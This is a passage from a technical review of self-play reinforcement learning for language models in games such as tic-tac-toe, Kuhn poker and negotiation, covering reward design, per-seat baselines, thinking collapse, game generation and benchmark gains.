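| Mean score against itself | 0.7 → 12.1 | 0.4 → 5.8 |
| Mean score with people | 4.6 → 11.6 | 0.8 → 4.9 |
| Agreements with people | 33% → 64% | 13% → 77% |

Most of the improvement came from reaching deals more often. When the untrained model played against itself, it reached a deal in only 6.8% of games. It often failed because it invented items or submitted claims that didn't fit together. When Liao and colleagues left out the failed games, scores against people with $\lambda=0$ no longer rose with training. The model had learned to follow the rules, but apparently hadn't become better at negotiating.

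Under strict competition, training helped the model little outside self-play. The model learned to submit the items the other player should receive instead of its own. Two copies that both make this mistake still produce matching claims, so agreements in self-play went up. About 95% of its preliminary games with people ended without an agreement, and it didn't improve against GPT-4.

Strict competition also removed the reason to make a deal. When $\lambda=-1$, the player with the smaller share does better by refusing and scoring zero, so only an even split is acceptable to both. Few games produced a positive score to learn from, and Liao and colleagues had to add agreements that scored zero to the training data. Their result is therefore weak evidence against competition in general.

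Later work also suggests this. Liu and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues trained on tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker, where every legally finished game has a usable result. *Breaking the Impasse* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used zero-sum games played in free conversation, including a negotiation game. Training a base model with Liu and colleagues' method raised its average negotiation score against three commercial models from 1.0 to 16.8, though part of this gain probably reflects learning to play at all.

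But Wang and colleagues found that such training stalls. The copies of the model came to play in ways that led to the same result nearly every time. The baseline then matched the reward, so the advantage fell to zero and learning stopped. In negotiation, the win rate against a fixed Gemini model fell while the training reward and the length of games looked normal. A modified method that gives extra weight to rare results reached 32.4.

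Liao and colleagues also tried two open models, Mixtral 8x7B and LLaMA-2-70B, but both scored above zero too rarely to improve even in the first round. A designer should therefore check how often the untrained policy finishes a game and whether its results vary.

### Rewards on top of the result

Yuan and colleagues add several terms to the game's result:

| Part of the reward | Amount |
|---|---|
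| Tic-tac-toe result, doubled | −2, 0 or +2 |
| Kuhn poker chips | −2 to +2 |
| Mini Hanabi cards, shared | 0 to 4 |
| Reply in a valid format | +0.05 per reply |
| Invalid reply | −10, and the game ends |
| Short reply | up to +0.5 per reply |

They describe the scaling as giving every game a maximum reward of 4, but the numbers fit a common range of 4. Without scaling, the game with the largest rewards could dominate training. Games with equal ranges can still differ in their influence. For example, a game of tic-tac-toe that isn't drawn always ends with a reward of +2 or −2, whereas a hand of Kuhn poker does so only when both players bet.

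The −10 penalty for an invalid reply is five times the worst possible loss in tic-tac-toe or Kuhn poker. A policy that gives invalid replies 10% of the time loses an average of one point per reply to this penalty, so it can raise its reward a lot just by fixing its format. A rise in reward early in training may therefore reflect only better formatting.

Other environments penalize invalid replies less. In GlyphBench, an invalid reply only uses up a turn. This keeps penalties for invalid replies out of the reward, but a policy that keeps making them can waste a whole episode. Liao and colleagues' program explains the error and lets the model try again, but ends the game with zero for both players after five errors in a row. This lets more games continue, though the model may come to depend on corrections it won't get elsewhere.

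The term for length has the most room to distort play. For a reply of $l$ tokens it is

$$r_{\text{length}}(l)=0.5\cdot\max\!\left(0,\;1-\frac{l-11}{2048-11}\right)$$

As written, this is a bonus, although Yuan and colleagues call it a penalty. It adds 0.5 for the shortest valid reply and nothing for replies of 2,048 tokens or more. The first player in tic-tac-toe can make up to five moves, so very short replies can earn up to 2.5 points, more than the 2 points for a win. Because the bonus and the +0.05 for format are both added every turn, a policy earns more by winning late than by winning early. A true penalty on long replies would instead favour ending the game sooner.

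In practice this incentive was weak, because the tic-tac-toe model's replies averaged about 1,700 tokens, and a reply of that length earns a bonus of only 0.09. Removing the bonus raised the average to 1,954 tokens and left the tic-tac-toe score about the same. In Mini Hanabi, which this model had not trained on, removing it lowered the score from 50% to 38% of the maximum and doubled the share of games lost to overlong replies to 20%. The bonus was therefore useful here, but it could have a very different effect in a game with short replies and many turns.

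GlyphBench limits the total reward for an episode, which makes tasks easier to combine and caps how much a policy can gain by prolonging a game. A point may still be much easier to earn in one task than in another. In RLHF, the reward model uses raters' choices to estimate the penalty for each formatting error or extra paragraph, so developers don't have to set it themselves.

### Generating games and testing them

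Writing games by hand is slow. In *GAMESMITH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models write new ones, starting from the three games that Liu and colleagues used. The main danger is that the code runs without errors but implements a different game from the one described.

Each new game starts from one of three fixed templates. The template's code deals hidden cards, writes out what each player sees, reads the moves and assigns the reward. The generated code supplies only a few functions, such as those that determine which squares are legal or who has won. For a betting game, it mainly has to calculate the strength of a hand. In one of the new games, for example, the winner is the player whose card ranks have the higher sum modulo a fixed number. A faulty function may return the wrong winner, but it should not be able to reward both players, because the template assigns the reward.

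A designer model writes the specification, which gives the rules in plain language, settings such as the board size, and the kind of deduction the game should exercise. An engineer model then writes the functions. When a test fails, the engineer model receives the output and tries again. It needed 1.74 attempts per game on average.

Most of the tests run two copies of a game from the same random seed with the same moves and compare them. To check for leaks of hidden information in a game like Kuhn poker, the program gives the first player a queen, swaps the opponent's king for a jack and repeats the moves. What the first player sees must stay the same until the cards are shown. Another test changes the symbols on the board and checks that the results don't change. A further test has a simple bot play to maximise its own score. Li and colleagues added it after finding a negotiation game in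 which every trade hurt one side, so the bots never traded and every game was a draw. Random players had traded anyway, and the earlier tests had missed the problem.

These tests can't establish that the code follows the specification. To check this, a model from a different family, Qwen3-32B, writes a second version of the game from the specification alone. Both versions then run from the same 60 seeds, and any difference in results disqualifies the game.

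To check the tests, Li and colleagues made 30 faulty versions of the three original games. The tests caught all 30, but only the comparison with a second version caught a reversed winner. If the lower card wins at Kuhn poker, the rewards still add up to zero, every hand still ends and hidden cards stay hidden, so the other tests pass.

Two models can still misread a specification in the same way, so Li and colleagues checked ten accepted games by hand. Eight matched their specifications exactly. Of the other two, one had an extra rule for ending the game, and one rounded its scores, which changed the winner in 12 of 20,000 random cases.

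The program then checks for duplicates. When two games have similar statistics under random play, it runs both from the same 60 seeds and rejects the newer one if every result matches. Of 80 proposed games, 75 passed the replay tests and 26 entered the collection. Only five of the 49 games dropped after the replay tests can be traced in the logs to a particular check: three were duplicates, one had versions that disagreed, and one let the first player win just 5% of the time.

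With the three originals, this makes 29 families of games, which Li and colleagues expanded into 336 variants. Of these, 86 change a rule and 77 change the size of the game. The other 173 change only how the game looks in text, for example by using different marks on the board, so there are far fewer than 336 different games. These 173 may still be useful because they discourage a policy from memorising one layout.

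### Checks for a new game

- Work out the correct result of some finished games by hand and compare them with the program's. For Kuhn poker, this can cover all 30 hands.
- Change the opponent's hidden information, replay the same moves and confirm that the player's prompts stay the same.
- Send illegal, empty and overlong replies, and look at the reward each one produces.
- Have a second person or model write the game from its rules, then compare results from the same seeds.
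- Run random players and a simple bot. Li and colleagues require the bot's games to produce a winner at least 25% of the time, and they exclude games in which a random first player wins less than 10% or more than 90% of the time.
- Calculate the most a policy can earn without winning, and record the game's result separately from any bonuses and penalties.
- Let the untrained policy play a few hundred games to see how often it finishes and how much the results vary. During training, keep testing it against an opponent that isn't a copy of itself.

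## Training by self-play, step by step

In self-play, one model writes both the winning and the losing moves, and the training program can use only the final result to decide which text to encourage. SPIRAL, a method by Liu and colleagues, trains a model this way in a short loop. Several later methods keep the loop but change how it turns results into advantages.

### One round of training

1. The program picks a game at random and sets up the starting position.
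2. The policy writes its reasoning and a move for the first player, then for the second, and the two seats alternate until the game ends.
3. The rules give the first player a reward $R_0$ of +1, 0 or −1. The second player's reward is $R_1=-R_0$.
4. For each seat, the program subtracts a baseline from the reward to get an advantage.
5. Every reply from a seat receives that seat's advantage, and one update changes the parameters that both seats share.

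As a formula, the direction of the update is

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{p\in\{0,1\}}A_{G,p}\sum_{t\in T_p}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t,p,G)\Big]$$

Here $G$ is the game, $p$ is the seat, $T_p$ is the set of turns that seat played, $s_t$ is the position as the player saw it and $y_t$ is the reply. If the first player wins at tic-tac-toe on the seventh move, the update raises the probability of the winner's four replies and lowers the probability of the loser's three. Both changes act on the same parameters, but they don't simply cancel, because the replies answer different prompts.

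Liu and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters for 400 updates of 128 samples each, which took about 25 hours on eight H100 processors. They used no KL penalty, which would have discouraged the policy from moving away from its starting point. They also summed each token's contribution to the update without dividing by the length of the reply. Dividing would give each token in a long losing reply a smaller penalty than each token in a short one, so the policy could learn to reduce the penalty by writing longer replies.

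At the start of training, the average game lasted only 1.69 moves, so there was little play to learn from. The base model won 17.5% of its tic-tac-toe games against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, while a player that moved at random won 24.5%. By step 128, the average game lasted 7.6 moves, so much of the early improvement probably came from learning to make legal moves.

RLHF needs less bookkeeping, because no second player's reward depends on the first player's score.

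### Why each seat needs its own baseline

The second player's reward is the negative of the first player's, so their average is always zero and training on it would provide no training signal. Li and colleagues explain that self-play avoids this problem by treating each player in turn as the learner and the other player's moves as part of the environment.

Each seat needs its own baseline because one seat often has an advantage. If the first player wins 60% of games and loses the rest, that seat's average reward is +0.20 and the other seat's is −0.20. A single baseline for both seats would settle at zero, and subtracting zero changes nothing, so an expected win from the better seat would count for as much as an upset.

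Liu and colleagues' remedy, role-conditioned advantage estimation, keeps a running average for every combination of game and seat:

$$b_{G,p}\leftarrow \alpha\, b_{G,p}+(1-\alpha)R_p,\qquad A_{G,p}=R_p-b_{G,p}$$

They set the decay $\alpha$ to 0.95. If the first player's baseline is 0.20 before the game and the second player's is −0.20, the possible results give these values:

| Result | First player: new baseline | First player: advantage | Second player: new baseline | Second player: advantage |
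|---|---|---|---|---|
| First player wins | 0.24 | +0.76 | −0.24 | −0.76 |
| Second player wins | 0.14 | −1.14 | −0.14 | +1.14 |
| Draw | 0.19 | −0.19 | −0.19 | +0.19 |

An unexpected win changes the policy 1.5 times as much as an expected one, and a draw counts slightly against the player who had the more favorable role.

The program updates the baseline before subtracting it, so each baseline depends slightly on the result it is compared with. Strictly speaking, this breaks the rule that a baseline must not depend on the sampled output, but it does no harm here. Substituting the left-hand formula into the right-hand one gives $A=0.95\,(R-b_{\text{old}})$, so updating first only shrinks every advantage by 5%.

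In the baseline average, a result's weight halves after about 14 more games of the same kind. Older results have to count for less because the expected result of playing first or second changes as the policy learns. In Liu and colleagues' run, the first player's share of self-play wins rose from 42.7% at the start to 62.4% at the end. The early disadvantage may come from illegal opening moves, which would hurt the first player.

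### Thinking collapse

Without the seat baselines, the policy gradually stopped reasoning, which Liu and colleagues call thinking collapse. The traces shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and a whole reply might be just the word "bet" in an answer box. Accuracy in mathematics fell from 35% to 12%. With the baselines, traces stayed between 1,300 and 1,500 characters.

Liu and colleagues date the collapse inconsistently. They write in the introduction that it happens after 200 steps, but in the results section that the traces vanish within 100. When describing the training curves, they report that mathematics performance drops at around step 150 and that the gradient (the size of the update) falls almost to zero after step 200. Developers should therefore monitor the length of the traces from the first step.

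This failure is possible because the reward depends on the move and not on the text before it, and in a game as small as Kuhn poker a policy can often produce a decent move with little or no written reasoning. Once the policy gives one short reply nearly all the probability, the problem is hard to correct, because the policy rarely samples anything else and the gradient for a near-certain reply is close to zero whatever the advantage.

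Why the missing baseline should set this off is less clear. Liu and colleagues blame noise in the updates. Li and colleagues derive a formula for that noise which, under a simplifying assumption, makes it grow with

$$\sigma^2+(b-\mu)^2$$

where $\mu$ is the seat's true average reward and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of its results. For a seat that wins 60% of its games with no draws, $\mu$ is 0.20 and $\sigma^2$ is 0.96. Dropping the baseline raises the total from 0.96 to 1.00, which seems too little to wreck a run. For a seat that wins 90% of its games, the total goes from 0.36 to 1.00. Noise is a convincing explanation only if some of the games were that lopsided, and the published win rates average over all three games. The comparison is good evidence that the baseline helped in this setting but weaker evidence about why.

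### Giving each turn its own credit

SPIRAL gives all of a player's turns the same advantage. Yuan and colleagues instead credit each turn only with the rewards that come from that turn onwards. For a player in seat $p$, with reward $r_j$ on turn $j$ and $K$ turns in all,

$$R_k^{p}=\sum_{j=k}^{K} r_j^{p},\qquad A_k^{p}=R_k^{p}-\text{mean}(\mathbf{R}^{p})$$

The mean covers all the turns that any player in that seat took in the batch, so each seat again has its own baseline.

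In Mini Hanabi, their small cooperative card game, suppose a player has four turns with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The sums from each turn onwards are 2, 1, 1 and 1, so the later turns get no credit for the card that scored at the start. If the baseline, which is the seat's mean, is 1.2, the advantages are +0.8, −0.2, −0.2 and −0.2. The last turn gets a negative advantage even though it scored a point, because the same baseline is used at every stage of the game and there is less left to win near the end. This adds noise to the update but doesn't bias it, since the baseline doesn't depend on the move.

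Adding up the rewards before centring them removes an incentive to end games early. An earlier version of GRPO for step-by-step rewards centred each reward first. If the average reward is 0.5 per turn, centring first subtracts 0.5 for every turn the game lasts, so a policy can reduce the total subtracted by ending games early.

In tic-tac-toe the result arrives with the last move, so turn-level credit can distinguish early turns from late ones only through the small bonuses for format and length. Yuan and colleagues nevertheless report that their tic-tac-toe model needed turn-level credit. Without it, the model's score as second player in tic-tac-toe fell from 32 to 24 out of 100, and its score in Mini Hanabi fell from 50 to 35. But its score as second player in Kuhn poker rose from 3 to 28. Because the scores changed so much in both directions, it is hard to separate the effect of the method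 from ordinary variation between training runs.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that separate baselines matter when the seats have different prospects. Players in Mini Hanabi share every point, so the two seats earn similar rewards, and pooling them lowered the Hanabi-trained model's score only from 56 to 53. Pooling hurt the model trained on Kuhn poker much more. When it played Leduc Hold'em, a larger poker game, its score fell from 64 to 36 as first player and from 62 to 22 as second. They report no collapse of reasoning in the pooled runs, but their model, unlike Liu and colleagues' base model, could already reason at length before training.

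### Estimating a baseline for a game the policy has hardly played

A running average works when training returns to the same three games thousands of times. Li and colleagues trained on a collection with hundreds of variants, most of which come up only a few times in a run. With a decay of 0.95 and a starting value of zero, after five games the baseline has moved 23% of the way to the right value, so a seat with a true average of 0.60 would have a baseline of about 0.14.

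Their estimator, CRAB, combines two sources. One is the current batch, in which the policy plays each chosen variant $G$ times. For any one of those games, the program averages the results of the others from the same seat. The other source is a prior, a prediction from a linear model that the program fits to results from earlier batches. The model has a weight for each rule setting, each size setting and each seat, so it can estimate the first player's prospects on a large board with an unusual rule even if the policy has never met that combination. The blend is

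$$b=\frac{(G-1)\,\bar{y}+\kappa\, m}{(G-1)+\kappa}$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the average of the other results, $m$ is the prior and $\kappa$ is the number of games the prior counts for.

Suppose $G=5$ and $\kappa=4$, the values in the main runs. If the other four games from this seat produced three wins and one loss, the batch average is 0.5. With a prior of 0.1, the baseline is

$$b=\frac{4\times0.5+4\times0.1}{4+4}=0.3$$

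A win then has an advantage of +0.7 and a loss has an advantage of −1.3. If the policy plays each variant only once, there are no other results to average, so the baseline is the prior.

CRAB then adjusts for the position at each turn:

$$A_k=R-b-\lambda V(s_k)$$

$V$ estimates how promising the position is, from −1 to +1, using only what the player can see. In board games, if perfect play would settle the game within two moves, $V$ is that result. Otherwise, it is the average result of 16 random continuations. In betting games, $V$ depends mainly on the chance that the player's hand beats a random one. $\lambda$ is 0.5, so in the example above, a position worth +0.4 would lower the advantage of a win from 0.7 to 0.5.

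The adjustment takes some of the luck of the deal out of a game result, so the policy learns more from how it played its cards. Suppose $b$ is 0 and the program values a king in Kuhn poker at +1 and a jack at −1. Winning with the king earns an advantage of only +0.5, while winning by bluffing with the jack earns +1.5. Folding the king gives an advantage of −1.5, and losing with the jack gives −0.5.

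Li and colleagues tested the blend without the position term by freezing a policy partway through training and having it play about 1,500 games. The baseline's mean squared error was 0.240 with the batch average alone, 0.129 with the prior alone and 0.096 with the two together. The game results had a variance of 0.92, which a better baseline can't reduce, so by the noise formula above the blend lowers the total noise by only about 12% compared with the batch average.

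The difference looked larger in full training. When a 4-billion-parameter model was trained on the collection of new games with Liu and colleagues' estimator, its average on reasoning benchmarks fell below the starting level by step 40 and recovered only at the end. With CRAB, the average stayed above the starting level at every test. CRAB kept its advantage when the policy played each variant just once, which suggests that much of the advantage comes from the prior.

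### Rewarding the reasoning as well as the result

All these methods treat a win by careful calculation and a win by a memorised rule as equally good. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, try to separate them by having GPT-4 read the reasoning traces and give two scores, which then modify SPIRAL's advantage:

$$A_{\text{mod}}=A_{\text{game}}\cdot\varphi+\beta\,\psi$$

The transferability score $\varphi$ runs from 0 to 1. Abstract terms count for 35% of it, clear structure such as working through cases for 35%, and appeals to general principles for 30%. The evolution score $\psi$ runs from −1 to +1 and measures whether, over the whole game, the reasoning deepens (35%), adapts to the opponent (25%) and builds on earlier conclusions (40%). Feng and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.2.

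For example, a win might have a game advantage of 0.76. If the judge gives full marks for abstraction and half marks for structure and principles, $\varphi$ is 0.675. If the reasoning also deepens and is coherent but doesn't adapt, $\psi$ is 0.75. The modified advantage is then $0.76\times0.675+0.2\times0.75$, or about 0.66. If the reasoning behind a win consists only of observations such as "King beats Queen", $\varphi$ is 0 and the policy learns nothing from the win itself.

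The multiplication applies to losses too, so a losing player takes the full penalty if it reasoned abstractly and none if its reasoning was game-specific. As a result, $\varphi$ makes the policy learn mostly from games in which it reasoned abstractly, and abstract reasoning becomes more common only if it wins more than the baseline predicts. The $\psi$ term, by contrast, rewards a style directly, whatever the result, but by at most 0.2. It also gives an empty trace the lowest score, −1, which directly discourages thinking collapse.

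Using GPT-4 as a judge brings back the kind of opinion that a game reward was supposed to avoid. Its idea of transferable reasoning is a proxy for actual transfer, just as a preference reward model is a proxy for what people want. The $\varphi$ prompt covers vocabulary, structure and principles, but its scoring criteria don't include whether the reasoning is correct. Feng and colleagues present one Kuhn poker trace from their trained model as a formal expected value calculation, but it puts the loss from folding at 0 chips and the risk from calling a bet at 2. These losses should be 1 and 2 if the chip already in the pot counts, or 0 and 1 if it doesn't. The trace mixes the two methods, and a policy could earn high scores for producing more text like it.

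To check whether the scores depended on the choice of judge, Feng and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash score about 200 of the same games. Rank correlations between judges ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, so the scores are fairly consistent. But all three language models could give higher scores to phrases like "expected value", and their agreement doesn't establish that the scores predict transfer. Five human annotators, using much the same criteria as the reward, also rated the trained model's reasoning as more abstract than SPIRAL's, at 4.06 against 3.24 on a five-point scale.

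When Feng and colleagues raised $\beta$, the weight on the judge's opinion, from 0.2 to 0.3, scores fell on eight of their nine benchmarks. The pattern resembles over-optimisation against a reward model, although they changed the weight rather than the length of training. The judge costs only about \$100 per run because GPT-4 scores just a sample of the games. The rest receive the batch's average scores, which carry no information about the reasoning in those games.

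### Choosing an opponent

Liu and colleagues compared self-play with training against a random player and against two fixed models, Mistral Small 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. The random player was the worst opponent, and training against it collapsed. Careless play often beats random moves, so a win against them is poor evidence of good reasoning.

The fixed models allowed some learning. The table compares a policy that trained against Gemini with one that trained by self-play:

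| Training step | Gemini-trained policy: wins against Gemini | Self-play policy: wins against its own version from 16 steps earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.0% | 52.3% |
| 128 | 37.5% | 51.7% |
| 384 | 62.5% | 50.9% |

A fixed opponent can be too strong at first. If the policy loses every game, all its rewards are the same and it has no wins to imitate. Self-play avoids this because the opponent is always about as good as the policy.

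Liu and colleagues interpret the rise to 62.5% as a sign that the policy was exploiting Gemini's habits. The win rate alone can't establish that, since a player who was really improving would also win more often, and one who still loses about a third of the time has many losses to learn from. All three figures are also multiples of one-eighth, so they may come from very few games. Reasoning benchmarks provide better evidence. Policies that learned Kuhn poker against either fixed model scored slightly below the untrained model, while self-play on the same game produced a clear gain.

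Yuan and colleagues found a similar split. Training against a fixed expert raised their tic-tac-toe model's score as first player in that game from 75 to 88, but lowered its Connect Four score from 31 to 20. The Kuhn poker model trained this way did slightly worse than the self-play version even at Kuhn poker, and scored exactly zero in all five other games. These zeros, which include the cooperative games, suggest that the model may have lost the ability to produce usable moves in those games.

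A preference reward model is in some ways like a fixed opponent, since the policy can learn to exploit its weaknesses while it stays unchanged. Collecting new human judgements during training, as Ye and Benton did, serves the same purpose as updating the opponent.

Self-play scores can't show progress, so Liu and colleagues also tracked the policy's win rate against Gemini 2.0 Flash, which it never trained against. The win rate rose from 12.5% to 67.4%. A policy that plays only against its latest copy can cycle through the same strategies, like a rock-paper-scissors player who always counters the previous choice. Testing against several older versions can reveal this.

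### Signs of a failing run

| Sign | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning traces shrink towards a bare move | Winning doesn't require the trace, and noisy updates favour short replies | Keep a baseline for each game and seat; penalise empty traces |
| The gradient spikes, then falls almost to zero | One reply has nearly all the probability | Return to a checkpoint from before the spikes |
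| Draws keep rising, or repeated games all end the same way | The policy has mastered the game or settled into a habit | Add games or larger boards; give rare results more weight |
| Self-play stays near 50% and results against outsiders are flat | Learning has stalled or is going in circles | Test against older versions and use some of them as opponents |
| Game results improve while other reasoning gets worse | The policy is learning one game or one opponent | Stop earlier; train on more games; replace a fixed opponent with self-play |
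| Many replies reach the length limit | The policy is rambling or repeating itself | Penalise overlong replies and log the penalty separately |
| Returns fall towards zero | The learning rate may be too high | Lower it and restart from an earlier checkpoint |

Rising draws are a problem with small games. When Li and colleagues trained four models on SPIRAL's three games, draws rose from 7–13% of games at the start to 25–31% at the end. On their larger collection, draws ended at 5–15%. CRAB can hide the problem in the training logs because its prior and position terms keep every advantage away from zero, even when every available move leads to the same result. In that case, the advantages average out and give training no useful direction. Li and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring the share of draws and the share of repeated games that all end the same way.

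They penalize a reply of more than 15,360 tokens more heavily than a loss (−1.5 versus −1), so the policy scores higher by making a poor move than by reasoning past the limit.

The learning rate has to suit the number of games used for each update. Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained a policy on 6,144 episodes of Snake, divided into groups of different sizes. Groups of 32 allowed 192 updates, while groups of 512 allowed 12. With groups of 32, raising the learning rate from $10^{-6}$ to $5\times10^{-6}$ increased the final return on the easy level from 0.587 to 0.900. Doubling the rate to $10^{-5}$ made returns collapse towards zero.

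## Measuring gains outside the games

The claim that playing a game improves a language model's general reasoning dates from 2024. In *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues had models play Adversarial Taboo, a two-player conversation game. The attacker knows a secret word and tries to get the defender to say it without noticing, while the defender tries to work out the word. Each model played a copy of itself, learned from the results, and then scored higher on a range of reasoning benchmarks. Liu and colleagues criticise this work for using only a simple word game and for training the model offline, on batches of recorded games, instead of having it play new ones as it improved.

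### Reading the scores

Later studies trained on more games and compared the result with other kinds of training. The table gives average benchmark scores in per cent.

| Study | Starting model | Before | Comparison | After game training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 (imitating a larger model's games) | 44.5 |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 (same) | 49.6 |
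| Liu and colleagues | Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 (same) | 33.8 |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 (same) | 25.9 |
| Liu and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 (same) | 61.8 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 60.7 | 63.8 (SPIRAL) | 62.8 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 62.5 (imitation stage only) | 64.9 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 70.3 (same) | 73.1 |
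| Li and colleagues | Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 47.9 (same) | 48.8 |
| Li and colleagues | GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 65.1 (same) | 65.4 |
| Creus Castanyer and colleagues | Qwen3.5-4B | 56.0 | 62.3 (mathematics training) | 63.5 |

Liu and colleagues average scores over eight benchmarks, Yuan and colleagues over seven, and Li and colleagues over thirteen, while Creus Castanyer and colleagues use 31 kinds of problem from Reasoning Gym. The studies also differ in their prompts, length limits and number of attempts per question. Qwen3-4B-Base scores 34.0 before training in one study and 45.5 in another, so scores from different studies shouldn't be ranked together.

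Some of the benchmarks behind these averages are very small. If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, the choice of questions alone gives its score a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so a score of 50% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, and one more right answer adds 3.3 points. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, and the standard error at the same score is about 3.6 points. Testing two models on the same questions removes part of this noise from the difference between their scores. Averaging repeated attempts also helps, and Liu and colleagues use 32 attempts per problem on AIME. Measuring how much the result would change if someone repeated the training still requires several training runs.

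### Better-trained models gain less

Self-play on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game raised the average scores of Liu and colleagues' three base models by 8.0 to 10.5 points. The same method added only 2.0 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, and 1.4 points for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1.

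The most likely explanation for Llama's small gain is that ordinary training after pretraining already teaches much of what a base model learns from games. Llama had room to improve, since it started with the lowest average of the five models. Size doesn't explain the pattern, because the Qwen base models with 4 and 8 billion parameters gained almost the same amount.

Liu and colleagues' results on the games themselves fit this explanation. They tested models against Gemini 2.0 Flash in six games, three of which were new to the trained model. The 4-billion-parameter base model won 18.7% of its games on average, and self-play raised this to 59.5%. An instruction-tuned model without game training won 57.6%.

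Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, which could already write long reasoning traces, for 200 updates on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and Mini Hanabi. Its average score on seven benchmarks rose from 60.74 to 62.79. Most of that gain came from AQUA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, where its score rose from 39.8 to 52.0. The average of the other six rose only from 64.2 to 64.6. The trained model got one fewer problem right on AIME and nine fewer on GPQA-Diamond.

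Even the AQUA gain may not reflect better algebra. The untrained model scored 39.8 on the ordinary test, but 80.7 when Yuan and colleagues ran several copies of it in a cooperative or competitive system and evaluated that system with different software. This difference suggests that the ordinary test missed many answers the model could already give.

The results inside those multi-agent systems are stronger. In MAD (Multi-Agent Debate), where copies of the model argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, training raised the average score from 72.5 to 76.0. In AutoGen, where the copies work together, it rose from 79.1 to 82.2. A second model, with 8 billion parameters, gained 2.6 points in MAD and 3.9 in AutoGen. Four gains of similar size, across two models and two systems, are less likely to be luck. The largest single gain that Yuan and colleagues highlight, ten points on AIME,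 is weaker evidence because it amounts to three more problems out of 30.

The models in the table have between 4 and 12 billion parameters. The largest commercial models have already had a great deal of reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. Since the gains depend so much on earlier training, these results are a poor basis for predicting what the same games would do for those models.

### How much comes from a stronger teacher

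A model can also learn from games by imitating a better player. To compare this with self-play, Liu and colleagues had Qwen3-32B play itself, collected 25,000 winning sequences of moves with their reasoning, and trained each smaller model to reproduce them. Imitation raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score by 5.7 points, about half as much as self-play did. It lowered the DeepSeek model's average by 2.1 points.

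Self-play had a higher average than imitation for all five models. Liu and colleagues also say it beat imitation on every benchmark. That is true for the Qwen base models, but Llama scored higher with imitation on MATH-500 (51.8 against 49.8) and on OlympiadBench, another set of competition problems.

Li and colleagues used both methods in sequence. Their student model first learned from 8,208 records of Qwen3-32B playing their collection of generated games, a form of distillation. It then trained by self-play for up to 200 updates. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the total gain of 19.4 points divides as follows:

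$$64.9-45.5=\underbrace{(62.5-45.5)}_{17.0\text{ from distillation}}+\underbrace{(64.9-62.5)}_{2.4\text{ from self-play}}$$

Li and colleagues report a much larger average gain from distillation than Liu and colleagues do, and much of the difference comes from the choice of benchmarks. Li and colleagues also distilled the same base model from the teacher's play of the three original games. This added 7.1 points on the five mathematics benchmarks that the two studies share, compared with 5.7 in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Li and colleagues' overall average includes six logic and tracking tasks on which the student improved much more.

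The 17-point gain also reflects the teacher more than the games. As a control, Li and colleagues had the same teacher solve logic puzzles, spatial problems and competition mathematics, kept only its correct solutions, and trained the student on an equal number of tokens. This raised Qwen3-4B-Base to 60.8, and the student trained on games scored only 1.7 points higher. The margin was 3.1 points for Qwen3-8B-Base and 3.3 points for GLM-4-9B.

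For Mistral-Nemo, a model with 12 billion parameters, the control did better than the games by 5.8 points. Distillation from the generated games raised the model's average from 43.1 to 47.9 but lowered its GPQA-Diamond score from 32.2 to 20.1. Distillation from the three original games lowered the average slightly, to 42.7, and the GPQA-Diamond score to 16.9. Li and colleagues call Mistral-Nemo the weakest of their models, which may partly explain these results. Gains in one family of models therefore may not carry over to another.

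Self-play after distillation added between 0.3 and 2.8 points, depending on the model. Li and colleagues report the self-play scores at a checkpoint selected during training, but the distilled models' scores at the end of training. This difference tends to favour self-play, and a gain of 0.3 points is small enough for it to matter.

The two stages also use very different amounts of compute. Li and colleagues' twelve self-play runs averaged roughly 760 GPU-hours each (about 9,100 in total), while their sixteen distillation runs averaged about 23. A developer with access to a stronger model should therefore try distillation first. Self-play is more useful when no stronger teacher is available, and Liu and colleagues' results show that a base model can gain a good deal without one.

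Distillation on the games still has a practical advantage over Li and colleagues' control, which needed datasets with known answers to filter the teacher's solutions. Collecting the teacher's games required no such datasets, and the same games can then supply rewards for self-play.

### Games compared with mathematics and code

Creus Castanyer and colleagues made a more direct comparison by training three copies of Qwen3.5-4B with reinforcement learning, one on 100 GlyphBench games, one on 100 mathematics problems and one on 100 programming problems. All three runs used the same learning rate and 1,024 attempts per update. After 100 updates, the copy trained on games had raised its average return on new instances of those games from 0.012 to 0.319, out of a maximum of 1.

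Each policy then attempted 3,100 Reasoning Gym problems three times each, with up to 32,768 tokens per answer. The games policy got 63.48% of its attempts right, compared with 62.29% for the mathematics policy, 58.98% for the code policy and 56.04% for the untrained model. It led the mathematics policy by 1.19 points, with a 95% interval from 0.38 to 2.02. That interval accounts for the choice of problems but not for variation between training runs, and there was only one run per domain.

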